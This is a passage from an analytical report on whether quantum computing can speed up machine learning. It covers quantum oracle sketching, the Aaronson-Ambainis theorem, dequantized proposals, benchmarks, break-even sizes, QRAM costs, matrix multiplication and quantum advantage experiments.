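Zhao and colleagues' memory result concerns common tasks on classical data: solving linear systems, classifying records, and reducing many features to a few. The quantum algorithms for these tasks access data through an oracle, an operation that acts on many data items in superposition. Quantum oracle sketching builds an approximate oracle from a stream of samples, without QRAM.

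Suppose there are 1,000 items, each with a hidden bit, and the algorithm needs to reverse the sign of every item whose bit is 1. Ten qubits can hold a superposition of all the items. Each item's amplitude has an angle, called its phase, and rotating the phase by 180 degrees reverses the sign. Each sample gives a random item and its bit. If the bit is 1, the computer rotates that item's phase by a small angle. It then discards the sample. With 100,000 samples, each item turns up about 100 times, so rotating by 1.8 degrees each time adds up to about 180 degrees for each item whose bit is 1.

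The number of appearances varies by about 10 either way, which shifts the phase by 18 degrees. Taking more samples with smaller rotations reduces this error, which is proportional to *N*/*M* for *N* items and *M* samples. Random rotations in general would give an error of about *N*²/*M*, and needing *N*² samples would cancel the advantage. Here each rotation affects a single item, so errors on different items don't compound.

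An algorithm that uses the oracle *Q* times needs a new sketch each time, and each sketch must be *Q* times more accurate to keep the total error fixed. The number of samples therefore grows with *Q*². Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this, and extended the technique to lists and sparse matrices. Another procedure measures the final quantum states in a way that preserves the signs of the answers. An ordinary computer can then use the results to build a small classical model that labels any number of new records, provided they are sparse and not too close to the boundary between classes.

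### What the advantage in memory amounts to

A quantum machine whose size is polynomial in log *N* can solve a linear system of dimension *N* with about *N* samples. A classical machine with memory *N*^0.99, or about 870,000 units when *N* is 1,000,000, fails with the same number of samples. The theorem holds for any exponent below 1. For classification and dimension reduction, the number of features replaces *N* in the memory bounds.

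The proof constructs data that scatters each useful bit across a block of about *N* noisy samples. A classical machine with memory *S* can carry at most *S* bits from one block to the next, so it can collect about *SM*/*N* bits from *M* samples. If it needs *C* bits to solve the problem, *SM* must be at least about *NC*. The quantum machine uses about *NQ*² samples, and a classical machine limited to that number needs a memory of at least *C*/*Q*². A more than quadratic advantage in queries therefore implies an advantage in memory. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some dequantized algorithms, including recommendation systems, may still save exponential amounts of memory.

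The theorems about samples and time are narrower:

- If the source of the data stays fixed, a classical machine with too little memory fails at the quantum machine's sample count. There is evidence, but no proof, that it would need superpolynomially more time, meaning more than any fixed power of *N*.
- If the data keep changing while the underlying pattern stays roughly the same, a classical machine with too little memory provably needs superpolynomially more samples, and so more time.
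- If the classical machine has memory of about *N*, its running time grows at about the same rate as the quantum machine's. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may be faster in practice, because classical operations are faster.

Most AI developers are in the last position, because they can store their training data. The quantum method is more attractive where storage is impossible. Quantum Frontiers gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, whose operators keep perhaps one event in a hundred thousand.

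The lower bounds come from specially constructed data, so the evidence for real data is a set of numerical comparisons. Besides film reviews and RNA measurements from single cells, Zhao and colleagues used newsgroup posts and chemical compounds. The quantum circuits would be too large to simulate, so they calculated the exact solution to which the quantum method provably converges, measured its accuracy, and counted the qubits with a formula. The formula gives about 55 logical qubits for 50,000 texts with 100,000 word features and at most 30,000 nonzero entries in any row or column. Doubling the numbers of texts and features adds two or three qubits.

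The millionfold saving on the film reviews and RNA data, with fewer than 60 logical qubits, is relative to methods that store the whole data matrix. The saving is about ten-thousandfold relative to classical streaming algorithms, which also discard each record after use. This second comparison seems fairly robust, since two adaptive algorithms that give more memory to informative features raised accuracy by at most 7 percentage points at intermediate memory sizes and by 0.2 at the largest. Zhao and colleagues did not test methods tailored to each data set.

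The absolute saving is small, however. A million times 60 is 60 million stored numbers, which at eight bytes each take up about half a gigabyte and fit on a phone. The quantum method probably also needs more data. In a simple version, the number of passes over the data needed to label a record depends on the record's distance from the class boundary, and a distance of 10⁻⁴ implies around 10⁸ passes. Zhao and colleagues consider such worst-case estimates misleading, since a rough calculation may still give the right label. They have not measured how much data the method actually needs, and they limit their empirical claim to memory.

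Earlier quantum memory advantages were less robust. Voronova (2026), in *Four Ways to Stream*, explains that several of them relied on an unfavourable order of the data. In the basic example, a long list of bits arrives before any questions about pairs of bits. A classical machine has to remember many bits because it doesn't know which pairs will matter. If the order is random, a question soon arrives and the machine only has to wait for the two bits it concerns. This objection doesn't apply to Zhao and colleagues' theorems, which already assume random samples. However, measuring a quantum memory uses it up. Their qubit counts cover one prediction at a time, and each further prediction needs a new run on fresh samples unless the user builds the classical model. Other researchers have extended the method to graphs in *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral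 Estimation* (2026).

Existing machines cannot run the method usefully. *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) identifies two requirements that they do not generally meet together. The quantum state has to survive the entire stream, including any wait for samples. The control system has to feed each new sample into a computation already in progress, whereas most quantum computing services accept a complete job and return the result at the end.

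Markidis therefore tried an offline version, in which an ordinary computer collects the samples and compiles them into a circuit beforehand. The task was to match each of 32 artificial DNA sequences with a relative. In an ideal simulation, 8,192 samples gave 99% accuracy, even though the sequences contained 16,288 short fragments. Circuit length was the obstacle, since in a smaller test with nine qubits and 1,024 samples, the compiled circuit needed 398,000 two-qubit operations even after Markidis merged repeated rotations. At one error per thousand operations, a single run would have about 400 errors. The offline version also loses the proven memory advantage, because an ordinary computer has to store the circuit description.

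### The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

A theorem from November 2026 limits where other large quantum speedups can exist. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, used an AI system to prove a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made more than 15 years earlier, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the proof. The theorem concerns algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits. If a quantum algorithm needs *T* queries to the string, then on most strings a classical algorithm can estimate the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes using a number of queries polynomial in *T*.

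The proof uses the fact that the quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2*T*. A bit's influence is the average squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips. Turturean proved that if a polynomial of degree *d* has values between 0 and 1 and variance *v*, some bit has influence at least (*v*/*d*)⁷. A classical algorithm can read the most influential bit, substitute its value into the polynomial, and repeat until the result barely depends on the remaining bits. The total influence is at most 2*T*, so this usually ends after polynomially many readings.

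The hard part was showing that an influential bit exists. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving each bit of an input a weight, so that flipping any group of bits changes the polynomial by at most the group's total weight. Earlier researchers had shown that the weights need only add up to about *d*². The new step shows that a function with such small weights at every input must have an influential bit. A second proof soon followed in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026).

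"Polynomially many" can still be an enormous number. Turturean's bound on the number of classical queries is (4*T*)⁸ / (ε¹⁴δ⁸), where *T* is the number of quantum queries, ε the permitted error and δ the share of inputs on which the method may fail. With *T* = 10 and both ε and δ at 10%, the bound is about 7 × 10³⁴. The theorem rules out an exponential reduction in queries, but quadratic, quartic and some larger reductions remain possible.

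Large savings therefore require structure in the input. Shor's algorithm relies on a function that repeats at regular intervals, a property that only a tiny fraction of possible inputs have. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, rejects claims on social media that the theorem ends hopes of quantum advantage. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm or the simulation of physics and chemistry, and it covers only yes-or-no questions. For search problems, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry showed in 2022 that quantum computers can need exponentially fewer queries even with random inputs. As Swayne notes, the theorem also concerns only the number of queries, so it sets no general limit on computing time. Quantum oracle sketching is also unaffected because its lower bounds concern memory and specially constructed data.

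For AI, the theorem mainly helps forecasters identify bad claims. They can now dismiss a claim that quantum computers need exponentially fewer queries to answer yes-or-no questions about arbitrary data. The theorem does not exclude an exponential speedup on text and images, which are far from random bits, but a credible claim has to name the structure that the algorithm exploits. The theorem changes expectations only modestly because, as Aaronson points out, most experts already doubted that the excluded speedups existed.

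### Trainable quantum circuits

Many researchers hope to find useful speedups by experiment, as happened with neural networks. They build a quantum circuit with adjustable rotation angles, measure its output on training data, and let an ordinary computer adjust the angles to reduce the error. Such circuits need no QRAM and can be small enough to run on current machines, but they have no general guarantee of outperforming classical methods.

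These circuits are often very hard to train. In 2018, Jarrod McClean and colleagues described what researchers now call barren plateaus, regions where changing any angle has almost no measurable effect. In a large circuit with random settings, the computation spreads over exponentially many amplitudes, and the effect of a single angle averages out. Suppose the typical slope halves with each added qubit. At 30 qubits it would be about one billionth, and detecting it above the random error would take around 10¹⁸ measurements. At a million measurements a second, one step of training would take over 30,000 years. Later work found that hardware noise also causes plateaus and that many circuits have exponentially many poor local solutions.

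Designers can avoid plateaus by restricting the circuit, but this may remove the quantum advantage. Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that circuits proven to have no plateaus usually confine the relevant part of the computation to a small space. A classical computer can often simulate the computation in that space, sometimes after a quantum computer has made some initial measurements. Researchers would then not need to train the circuit on a quantum computer.

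Some trainable quantum circuits are hard to simulate. Liu and colleagues' classifier is one, because an ordinary computer does all the optimization and simulating the quantum part efficiently would make the discrete logarithm problem easy to solve. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 proof and experiment by Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues, who trained generative quantum models beyond the reach of classical simulation. Zhao and colleagues, however, class both examples as contrived.

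A different reply is that proofs are a poor guide to what will work. Quantum Frontiers compares quantum AI today with machine learning before deep learning, when researchers relied on statistical analysis because they lacked the computers for large experiments. Reliable quantum computers might allow similar discoveries. This is a reasonable argument against ruling out trainable circuits, but it is not evidence that a large speedup exists, and any discovery would depend on hardware that is not yet available.

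### Counting the claims

The table below, compiled for this report, covers 14 proposals. Each had to include an argument for an exponential or at least superpolynomial advantage in machine learning, or in the linear algebra behind it, and use classical data. Most come from the literature on dequantization and from Zhao and colleagues' review of the field. Proposals are dated by their first public version.

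Proposals that nobody has dequantized fall into three groups. "Contrived" proposals have a proof or strong evidence of hardness, but only for a task built to show an advantage, and most also need an unproven assumption. "Conditional" proposals address general tasks but depend on fast data loading and other unproven conditions. "Standing" proposals have a full proof of the claimed advantage for a general task.

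| Year | Task | Present status | Years until dequantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Sparse linear systems, including data fitting | Conditional | – |
| 2013 | Clustering | Dequantized | 5 |
| 2013 | Principal component analysis | Dequantized | 5 |
| 2013 | Support vector machines, low-rank case | Dequantized | At most 7 |
| 2016 | Recommendations | Dequantized | 2 |
| 2016 | Low-rank linear systems | Dequantized | 2 |
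| 2017 | Generative model based on quantum states | Contrived | – |
| 2020 | Selecting random features | Dequantized | 6 |
| 2020 | Classification by discrete logarithm | Contrived | – |
| 2021 | Training wide neural networks | Conditional | – |
| 2023 | Classification based on factoring | Contrived | – |
| 2023 | Other learning tasks built from hard problems | Contrived | – |
| 2025 | Trainable generative models | Contrived | – |
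| 2026 | Classification and compression of data streams | Standing, for memory | – |

Of the 14 proposals, six have been dequantized, five are contrived, two are conditional, and one, which saves memory, has survived. None of the other 13 has been proven to give an exponential gain in running time on a general task when the time to load the data is included.

Of eight proposals for faster computation on general tasks, two (25%) have escaped dequantization. The true rate is very uncertain. Five of the six failures came from closely related methods within about two years, so they are hardly independent. Counting those five as one failure would raise the survival rate to two in four. A forecaster could therefore start with a 25% to 50% probability that a new general-purpose speedup will escape dequantization, before considering whether it is useful.

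Evidence of hardness matters much more than this average. Seven of the 14 proposals came with a proof or a complexity argument that classical computers would struggle, and none of these has been dequantized. The other seven relied on comparison with known classical methods, and six of them have been dequantized. *Quantum algorithms for supervised and unsupervised machine learning* (2013), which proposed the clustering speedup, is typical of this second group in claiming an exponential advantage over all known classical algorithms for comparing large vectors. But hardness is easiest to prove for contrived tasks, so evidence of it is a far better predictor of whether a speedup will last than of whether it will be useful in AI.

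The sample is biased in both directions. Researchers make more attempts to dequantize famous proposals, which exaggerates the failure rate, but the sample omits obscure proposals that failed unnoticed, which understates it. Recent claims have also had less time to fail, since the median time to dequantization was five years. Some labels are debatable, particularly whether a task is contrived or general. Reclassifying one or two cases would change the percentages considerably, but the sample would still contain no proven exponential reduction in the time needed to train or run a modern AI model.

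## Running time in practice: benchmarks, data loading and break-even sizes

Proofs about step counts don't establish how well quantum models learn from ordinary data or how long a useful calculation would take. To study learning, researchers have mostly simulated small quantum circuits on ordinary computers. They can use these simulations to compare accuracy but not to demonstrate a large gain in speed, because an ordinary computer can already run the circuits. Evidence on running time comes mainly from calculations about future error-corrected machines.

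### Benchmarks of learning models

In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) reviewed 55 papers on quantum machine learning that used the word "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% claimed that a quantum model had beaten a classical one, and only three found that it hadn't. Selective publication can produce this pattern even if quantum models are worse. Bowles and colleagues simulated 100 researchers who each tried 20 quantum models and published only the best. The true average score was 0.55 for quantum models and 0.65 for classical ones, but the published quantum average was 0.74.

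For their own comparison, Bowles and colleagues narrowed 3,500 papers to 29 influential proposals, drew 15 at random and implemented 12 models from the 11 papers that proved workable. They tested these on up to 160 data sets from six classification tasks, using circuits of at most 18 qubits, and compared them with standard rather than state-of-the-art versions of a simple neural network, a support vector machine and a convolutional network for images. They searched for good settings for every model. A classical model came first in each of the three model families, and the quantum models did not catch up as the tasks became harder. The team worked at Xanadu, a quantum-computing company, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

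They also removed entanglement, the correlations between qubits that can make a circuit hard to simulate. Without it, a classical computer can treat each qubit separately. The best quantum neural network did just as well without entanglement, though two others did worse. The best one combined a quantum circuit with classical layers, which may have done most of the learning.

Later benchmarks mostly gave similar results. *Quantum vs. classical* (Fellner, Kreplin and colleagues, 2025) compared five quantum and three classical models on 27 tasks in predicting chaotic systems. Even in noise-free simulation, the quantum models often failed to match simple classical ones of similar complexity. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of models and found no overall quantum advantage in prediction, stability or training time, though the quantum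 models showed some promise in filtering noise. *Benchmarking memory and nonlinear processing capacity of quantum recurrent neural networks* (Viqueira and Gómez, 2026) found that quantum and classical networks performed similarly, but the classical networks gained more from a larger memory. The quantum networks had greater capacity when good starting values could be found.

Much of this work concerns quantum kernels. A kernel measures how similar two records are, and a support vector machine uses it to classify new ones. A quantum kernel uses the overlap of two quantum states, as in Liu and colleagues' discrete-logarithm classifier. *Quantum Kernel Methods under Scrutiny* (Schnabel and Roth, 2024) covers over 20,000 trained models of this kind, but mainly compares quantum designs with each other. *Benchmarking Quantum Kernel Support Vector Machines Against Classical Baselines on Tabular Data*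 (Kakavand, Strohmeyer and Schlotter, 2026) reports on 970 experiments on nine data sets. None of its 29 quantum-classical comparisons showed a significant difference, and the one competitive quantum result, on breast cancer data, took about 2,000 times more computing. Kernels measured on an IBM quantum processor closely matched the simulated ones, so hardware noise doesn't explain the lack of an advantage.

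Bhalgami (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Quantum Kernel Methods for Classification*, suggests why earlier studies disagreed. A quantum kernel's accuracy depends on how the user scales the data before encoding them, and many studies fixed this scale while tuning the classical kernel. Tuning the scale raised the quantum kernels' average accuracy on four real data sets from 61.7% to 95.6%. They then performed about as well as a tuned classical kernel.

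Bhalgami also varied the number of features, the number of examples and the noise in artificial data, giving 324 combinations. The quantum kernel beat the best classical model in 66% of cases where a quantum circuit had generated the labels, but in only 4% and 21% of cases for the other two kinds of data. The quantum kernel is also slow to compute. Comparing every pair among 10,000 records requires 50 million different circuits, which would take about two months at 1,024 runs per circuit and, for illustration, 10,000 runs a second. An ordinary computer can calculate the same number of classical kernel values in seconds.

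Quantum models have sometimes beaten classical ones. Vhaduri, Gammon and Dibbo (2026), in *Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?*, reported about 90% accuracy for a quantum support vector machine on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, against 85% for a classical one, but the quantum version needed more computation. Differences in tuning can produce much larger gaps than this, as Bhalgami's results show. In *Quantum entanglement provides a competitive advantage in adversarial games* (2026), an entangled circuit with 56 adjustable parameters beat a classical network with 64, but a classical network with 4,096 beat every quantum model.

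The value of entanglement also varies. *Classical SU(2) Models Match or Exceed Shallow Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) found that entanglement raised scores by less than one percentage point on two simple image sets and lowered them by nine points on a harder one when the circuit received features from a strong classical network. *The Role of Quantum in Hybrid Quantum-Classical Neural Networks* (2026) found only a slight, statistically insignificant benefit.

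Of the nine direct comparisons with classical models described here, only Vhaduri and colleagues' showed a clear quantum lead in accuracy that did not depend on limiting the classical model to a tiny size. None had faster computation as a main finding. One clear lead in nine suggests a starting probability of roughly 10% that a small quantum model will beat a well-tuned classical one on standard data, though this may not apply to machines too large to simulate. A single reported win should raise that probability very little, because selective publication would make such reports common even if quantum models were no better.

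### Break-even size

Suppose a quantum method takes *N* steps, the best classical method takes *N*ᵏ, and each quantum step takes *S* times as long as a classical one. The two methods take the same time when *NS* = *N*ᵏ, so the break-even point is *N* = *S*^(1/(*k*−1)).

If *S* is 10¹⁰ and a quantum step takes 10 microseconds, a quadratic speedup (*k* = 2) breaks even after 10¹⁰ quantum steps, or about 28 hours. A quartic speedup (*k* = 4) breaks even after about 2,150 steps, or 0.02 seconds.

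Published estimates of *S* vary with the task and the classical competitor. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compares a single classical chip about as large as Nvidia's A100 GPU with a hypothetical future quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits and 10-microsecond operations. The quantum computer could perform about 10,500 low-precision multiplications a second, while a specialized classical chip could perform 550 trillion.

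Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, assumed a smaller, earlier machine. Error correction would stretch one basic logic operation to about 170 microseconds. A very simple algorithm step with 100 such operations would take 17 milliseconds, against 33 nanoseconds on one classical processor core. One step of simulated annealing, an optimization method that tries random changes and keeps mainly the good ones, would take 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on a classical core. Because classical computers can often split such work among many processors, they repeated the calculation with the classical side a thousand or a million times faster.

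The table gives the break-even times. Those for Hoefler and colleagues come from applying the formula to their published speeds.

| Assumptions | *S* | Quadratic | Cubic | Quartic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers above | 10¹⁰ | 28 hours | 1 second | 0.02 seconds |
| Hoefler and colleagues, one multiplication per step | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 58 days | 22 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Babbush and colleagues, simple step, 1,000-fold classical parallelism | 5 × 10⁸ | 100 days | 6 minutes | 14 seconds |
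| Babbush and colleagues, annealing, million-fold classical parallelism | 6 × 10¹³ | 880,000 years | 40 days | 5 hours |

Real algorithms usually need many operations per step, which lengthens the break-even time in proportion. Hoefler and colleagues therefore calculated how many operations each step could contain for a quantum computer to break even within about two weeks. The limit was 0.2 low-precision multiplications per step with a quadratic speedup, 45,800 with a cubic one and 2.8 million with a quartic one. They concluded that quadratic speedups are too small to be practical, including those proposed for training machine learning models.

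This conclusion is weaker for tasks that classical computers cannot split up. Hoefler and colleagues found that a quadratic speedup would leave room for several thousand operations per step if the classical chip did one operation at a time, which they call an extremely unrealistic worst case. Better error correction would also help, because with a quadratic speedup, making quantum steps ten times faster cuts the break-even time a hundredfold. In the annealing example with thousandfold classical parallelism, making quantum steps a hundred times faster cuts the break-even time from 880 years to 32 days, and making them a thousand times faster cuts it to under eight hours.

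Break-even times lengthen as classical computers improve. If classical computing per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year while the quantum computer's speed and the classical budget stay fixed, *S* rises 54-fold in ten years. In the round-number example, the quadratic break-even time then grows from 28 hours to about two months, but the quartic one grows only from 0.02 to 0.08 seconds. A forecast based on a quadratic speedup thus depends heavily on which technology improves faster.

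*Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) and *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (2025) model a break-even size that falls as quantum hardware improves. The first paper also predicts that researchers will find more efficient versions of quantum algorithms once they have large machines to test them on. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) finds that classical computers are still faster and cheaper for a search problem with a quadratic quantum speedup. A US workshop report, *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), warns that overhead may put the break-even point beyond any problem size of practical interest.

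A forecaster can therefore dismiss most claims of sudden acceleration that rest on a quadratic speedup, unless they also include a large improvement in error correction or concern work that classical computers cannot do in parallel. Quartic and exponential speedups pass this test much more easily, but the formula leaves out the time needed to load data.

### Loading data and the cost of QRAM

Hoefler and colleagues estimated that their future quantum computer could take in at most one gigabit of data a second. Even that rate assumes that all 10,000 logical qubits are used for input and that each bit needs only one operation. The A100 GPU can read data from its memory at about 10,000 gigabits a second. At these rates, reading ten terabytes of text would take the quantum computer 22 hours and the A100 eight seconds.

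A single 22-hour pass might be acceptable in a training run that lasts months, but quantum algorithms often read the data many times. Measurement destroys the state that holds the data, so the computer may have to load everything again for each repetition. Storing the data in the amplitudes of a few qubits doesn't avoid this work. Appel (2026) explains in *Quantum Encoding Agents* that the number of successive operations needed to prepare this state grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Loading a billion arbitrary numbers into 30 qubits therefore takes on the order of a billion operations.

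QRAM is meant to solve this problem. In a common design, quantum switches form a binary tree with the stored items at the bottom. An address enters at the top, and each switch on its path sends it left or right. An address in superposition follows many paths at once, so every switch has to preserve its quantum state. A memory with a billion items needs about a billion switches. If each switch were a single logical qubit made of 100 to 1,000 physical qubits, the memory would need 100 billion to a trillion physical qubits, far more than any existing quantum computer has.

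A smaller machine could instead reuse a few qubits and go through the items one at a time, but each query would then take at least a billion operations, because any item could be part of the superposition. A billion operations take a second at Hoefler and colleagues' rate, while a GPU can read a billion bits in a ten-thousandth of a second.

The hardware that supports a large QRAM might also be able to do the whole job classically. Error-corrected qubits need constant control signals, and classical processors have to interpret their error checks. Babbush and colleagues expect even a modest quantum computer to need thousands of processor cores for this. If a QRAM with a billion switches had one tiny processor per switch, the processors could each take one item, check all the items at once, and combine the answers in about 30 rounds. A quantum search of the same data would need about 25,000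 QRAM queries, one after another.

This argument would not apply to a passive QRAM, in which a signal such as a particle of light travels through the switches without outside control or error correction. It could take few resources to run, but it would need extremely reliable switches, and a useful version remains hypothetical. Anyone making a claim that relies on QRAM should therefore say whether the memory is passive and count the resources it needs.

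Data loading matters even for the quartic speedup that Chakrabarti and colleagues proved to be the largest possible for several linear-algebra tasks. In the round-number example, this speedup breaks even at about 2,150 queries. At that point, ignoring constants, the matrices in their proof would have about 20 trillion entries. The A100 would take two seconds to read one unknown sign per entry. The quantum computer would take six hours, or about a year and a half if it had no QRAM and had to reread the entries for every query. Both quantum times are far longer than the 0.02 seconds in the table.

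Quantum computers are better suited to problems with little input and a lot of computation. Hoefler and colleagues consider chemistry and materials science the most promising applications. In linear algebra, loading the data is not an obstacle when a short formula generates the matrix, but no such formula exists for most AI training data.

### Faster matrix multiplication as a classical comparison

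Large constant factors can also cancel out the gains from classical algorithms. Matrix multiplication is a good test because AI chips spend much of their time on it. The standard method multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*³ steps. In 1969, Volker Strassen reduced this to about *n*^2.81 by combining entries before multiplying them. For two-by-two matrices, his method uses seven multiplications instead of eight, but more additions. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any method can reach or approach arbitrarily closely. By 2024, researchers had lowered the best known upper bound on it to about 2.371. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described the hope that the true value is 2.

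In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI had published a proof in October that methods can reach this value, and that other researchers soon reproduced that result independently. The November paper adds a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent, and OpenAI formalized the value of the exponent in the proof checker Lean.

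The October proof did not provide an explicit algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs one that takes on the order of *n*^(2.25+γ) operations, where γ can be any positive number. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives another account with an explicit method. These results show how the number of operations grows with *n*, but not whether the method is fast at practical sizes, because the constant factor may be huge and may increase as γ shrinks.

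If the new method took *C* × *n*^2.25 steps, it would take fewer steps than the standard one only when *n* exceeded *C*^(4/3). For matrices with 10,000 rows, a realistic size in large AI models, *C* would have to be below 1,000. If *C* were a million, the break-even size would be 100 million rows, and a single matrix would fill 20 petabytes at two bytes per entry.

The November paper also gives a lower bound for any such method, which Maier reports as *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices. At *n* = 10,000 this is 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications for the standard method, so no exact method of this type could reduce the number more than 2,000-fold. Additions and data movement would reduce the gain in running time.

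Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing, and no AI chip is known to benefit from it. The method is only two months old, so its absence from commercial chips is weak evidence that it is impractical. Strassen's method is more informative because it is 57 years old. For matrices with 10,000 rows, using it at every scale would in principle reduce the number of multiplications about sixfold, yet AI software still mostly uses the standard method. Strassen's extra additions take time, move more data and can increase rounding errors, and AI chips have special circuits for multiplying small blocks in the standard way.

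If someone found a practical version of the new method, existing GPUs could probably run it after a software update. The gain could then reach users much sooner than a new kind of computer would, and it would raise the standard that quantum and other new machines have to beat.

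## Quantum advantage experiments and the classical simulations that answered them

A quantum computer has quantum advantage on a task if no available classical computer can do the task in reasonable time. The teams that have tested for this chose the tasks themselves. Typically a team runs a task on its quantum computer, estimates how long the best classical method it knows would take, and publishes the data. Other researchers then look for a faster classical method. The team's estimate covers only the methods it considered, so it is an upper limit on the time a classical computer would need, and often a very loose one.

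### Sycamore and the random circuits

In October 2019, Google announced that its 53-qubit Sycamore processor had completed in 200 seconds a random circuit sampling task that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. In this task, the processor applies a long sequence of randomly chosen operations, then measures its qubits to get a string of 53 bits. Some strings are more likely than others, and the aim is to produce strings with roughly the right frequencies.

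IBM estimated that the same supercomputer would need only two and a half days, but nobody ran that calculation. LaRose (2024) describes the later replies in *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage*. In March 2021, two researchers produced strings in five days on 60 GPUs, though many of the strings shared bits. By November, they and a colleague could produce a million independent strings in 15 hours on 512 GPUs. In June 2024, another team reported producing three million strings in 86 seconds on 1,432 GPUs, faster than Sycamore.

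These simulations exploited Sycamore's noise, since they only had to match its low score. Researchers score the output by averaging each string's probability under a noiseless circuit, multiplying by 2⁵³ and subtracting one. Perfect output scores about 1 and random strings score 0. Sycamore scored 0.002, roughly as if two strings in every thousand came from the intended circuit and the rest were random.

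The simulations used a tensor network, which represents each operation as a small table of numbers and links the tables that act on the same qubit. To find how likely a string is, a computer multiplies the tables and sums over all possible values of the links. If the intermediate tables don't fit in memory, it can fix some links at 0 or 1 and do a smaller calculation for each combination. Fixing 24 links produces about 17 million smaller calculations, and their sum is the exact answer.

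In November 2021, the team set eight links to 0 and ignored the alternatives. Each cut halves the fidelity, which measures how closely the calculated state matches the ideal one, so eight cuts leave 1/256, or 0.4%. That is still about twice Sycamore's level. The 2024 team did only 0.03% of its 17 million smaller calculations, then raised the score to 0.002 by selecting the likelier strings. Skipping calculations saves less work when the quantum computer is less noisy. Against a machine with 50% fidelity, it would only halve the work.

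Later random-circuit experiments have held up much better against classical simulation. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, knows of no full simulation of any of them. The closest to being simulated is a 56-qubit experiment from 2021 on the Chinese processor Zuchongzhi, for which a full simulation would take an estimated four days on 4,480 GPUs. The company Quantinuum has since run random circuits on 56 and 98 qubits at around 10% fidelity, compared with about 0.1% for the superconducting machines. In December 2024, Google's Willow chip took under five minutes to complete a task that Google estimated would take a classical computer 10²⁵ years.

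Nobody can directly score the largest experiments, because that would require the calculation that is supposed to be infeasible, so the teams extrapolate from smaller or simplified circuits. When other researchers later calculated Sycamore's true score, it agreed with Google's estimate, which supports this approach. Even so, fewer than half of the quantum researchers in an informal poll by Hangleiter believed anyone had achieved quantum advantage.

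Hagar (2026) is much more sceptical in *The NISQ Trap*. By Hagar's count, within 18 months all but one of the flagship demonstrations had been reproduced classically, been shown to have a structure that classical methods can exploit, or been covered by a theorem about simulating noisy circuits. Willow's random circuits are in the last group, although nobody has reproduced their output. These theorems assume that the error rate stays fixed as circuits grow, but Hangleiter points out that error rates have fallen at least as fast as qubit numbers have risen. An actual simulation is therefore stronger evidence against a particular claim than such a theorem is.

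### Photons that go missing

In boson sampling, a machine sends light through a network of beam splitters and records where the photons arrive. In December 2020, the team that built the Chinese machine Jiuzhang estimated that a classical computer would need 2.5 billion years to reproduce its data. In 2022, Xanadu estimated 9 billion years for its Borealis machine.

These machines lose many of their photons, which weakens the quantum correlations. In 2023, Changhun Oh and colleagues separated the output into a small quantum part, which a chain-shaped tensor network can represent, and a remainder that behaves like ordinary random noise. According to *FastMPS* (2025), this method can simulate experiments with up to 288 outputs in about an hour on hundreds of GPUs. Oh and colleagues used it to challenge four claims of quantum advantage. LaRose calls these claims only "weakly refuted", meaning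 that a foreseeable classical computer could probably simulate the experiments, but Hangleiter counts the experiments as simulated.

The Jiuzhang team responded with hardware that loses fewer photons. *Robust quantum computational advantage with programmable 3050-photon Gaussian boson sampling* (2025) estimates that this method would need over 10⁴² years to set up a simulation of Jiuzhang 4.0, which produces a sample in 25.6 microseconds. *Efficient simulation of low-entanglement bosonic Gaussian states in polynomial time* (2025) made progress on simulating the smallest version of the experiment but could not simulate the larger ones.

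### Magnets and other physical systems

Simulating physical systems is closer to practical use. In June 2023, IBM simulated interacting magnetic particles on 127 qubits, too many for a brute-force classical calculation. Within weeks, several groups reproduced the results on classical computers, in one case in seconds on a laptop.

The dispute over D-Wave's experiment has lasted much longer. D-Wave makes quantum annealers, which gradually weaken a magnetic field across a network of qubits while strengthening the couplings between them. In *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, King, Nocera and colleagues (2024) used this process to simulate disordered magnets and concluded that no known classical method could match the machine's accuracy in a reasonable time. D-Wave estimated that the largest problems would take the Frontier supercomputer nearly a million years.

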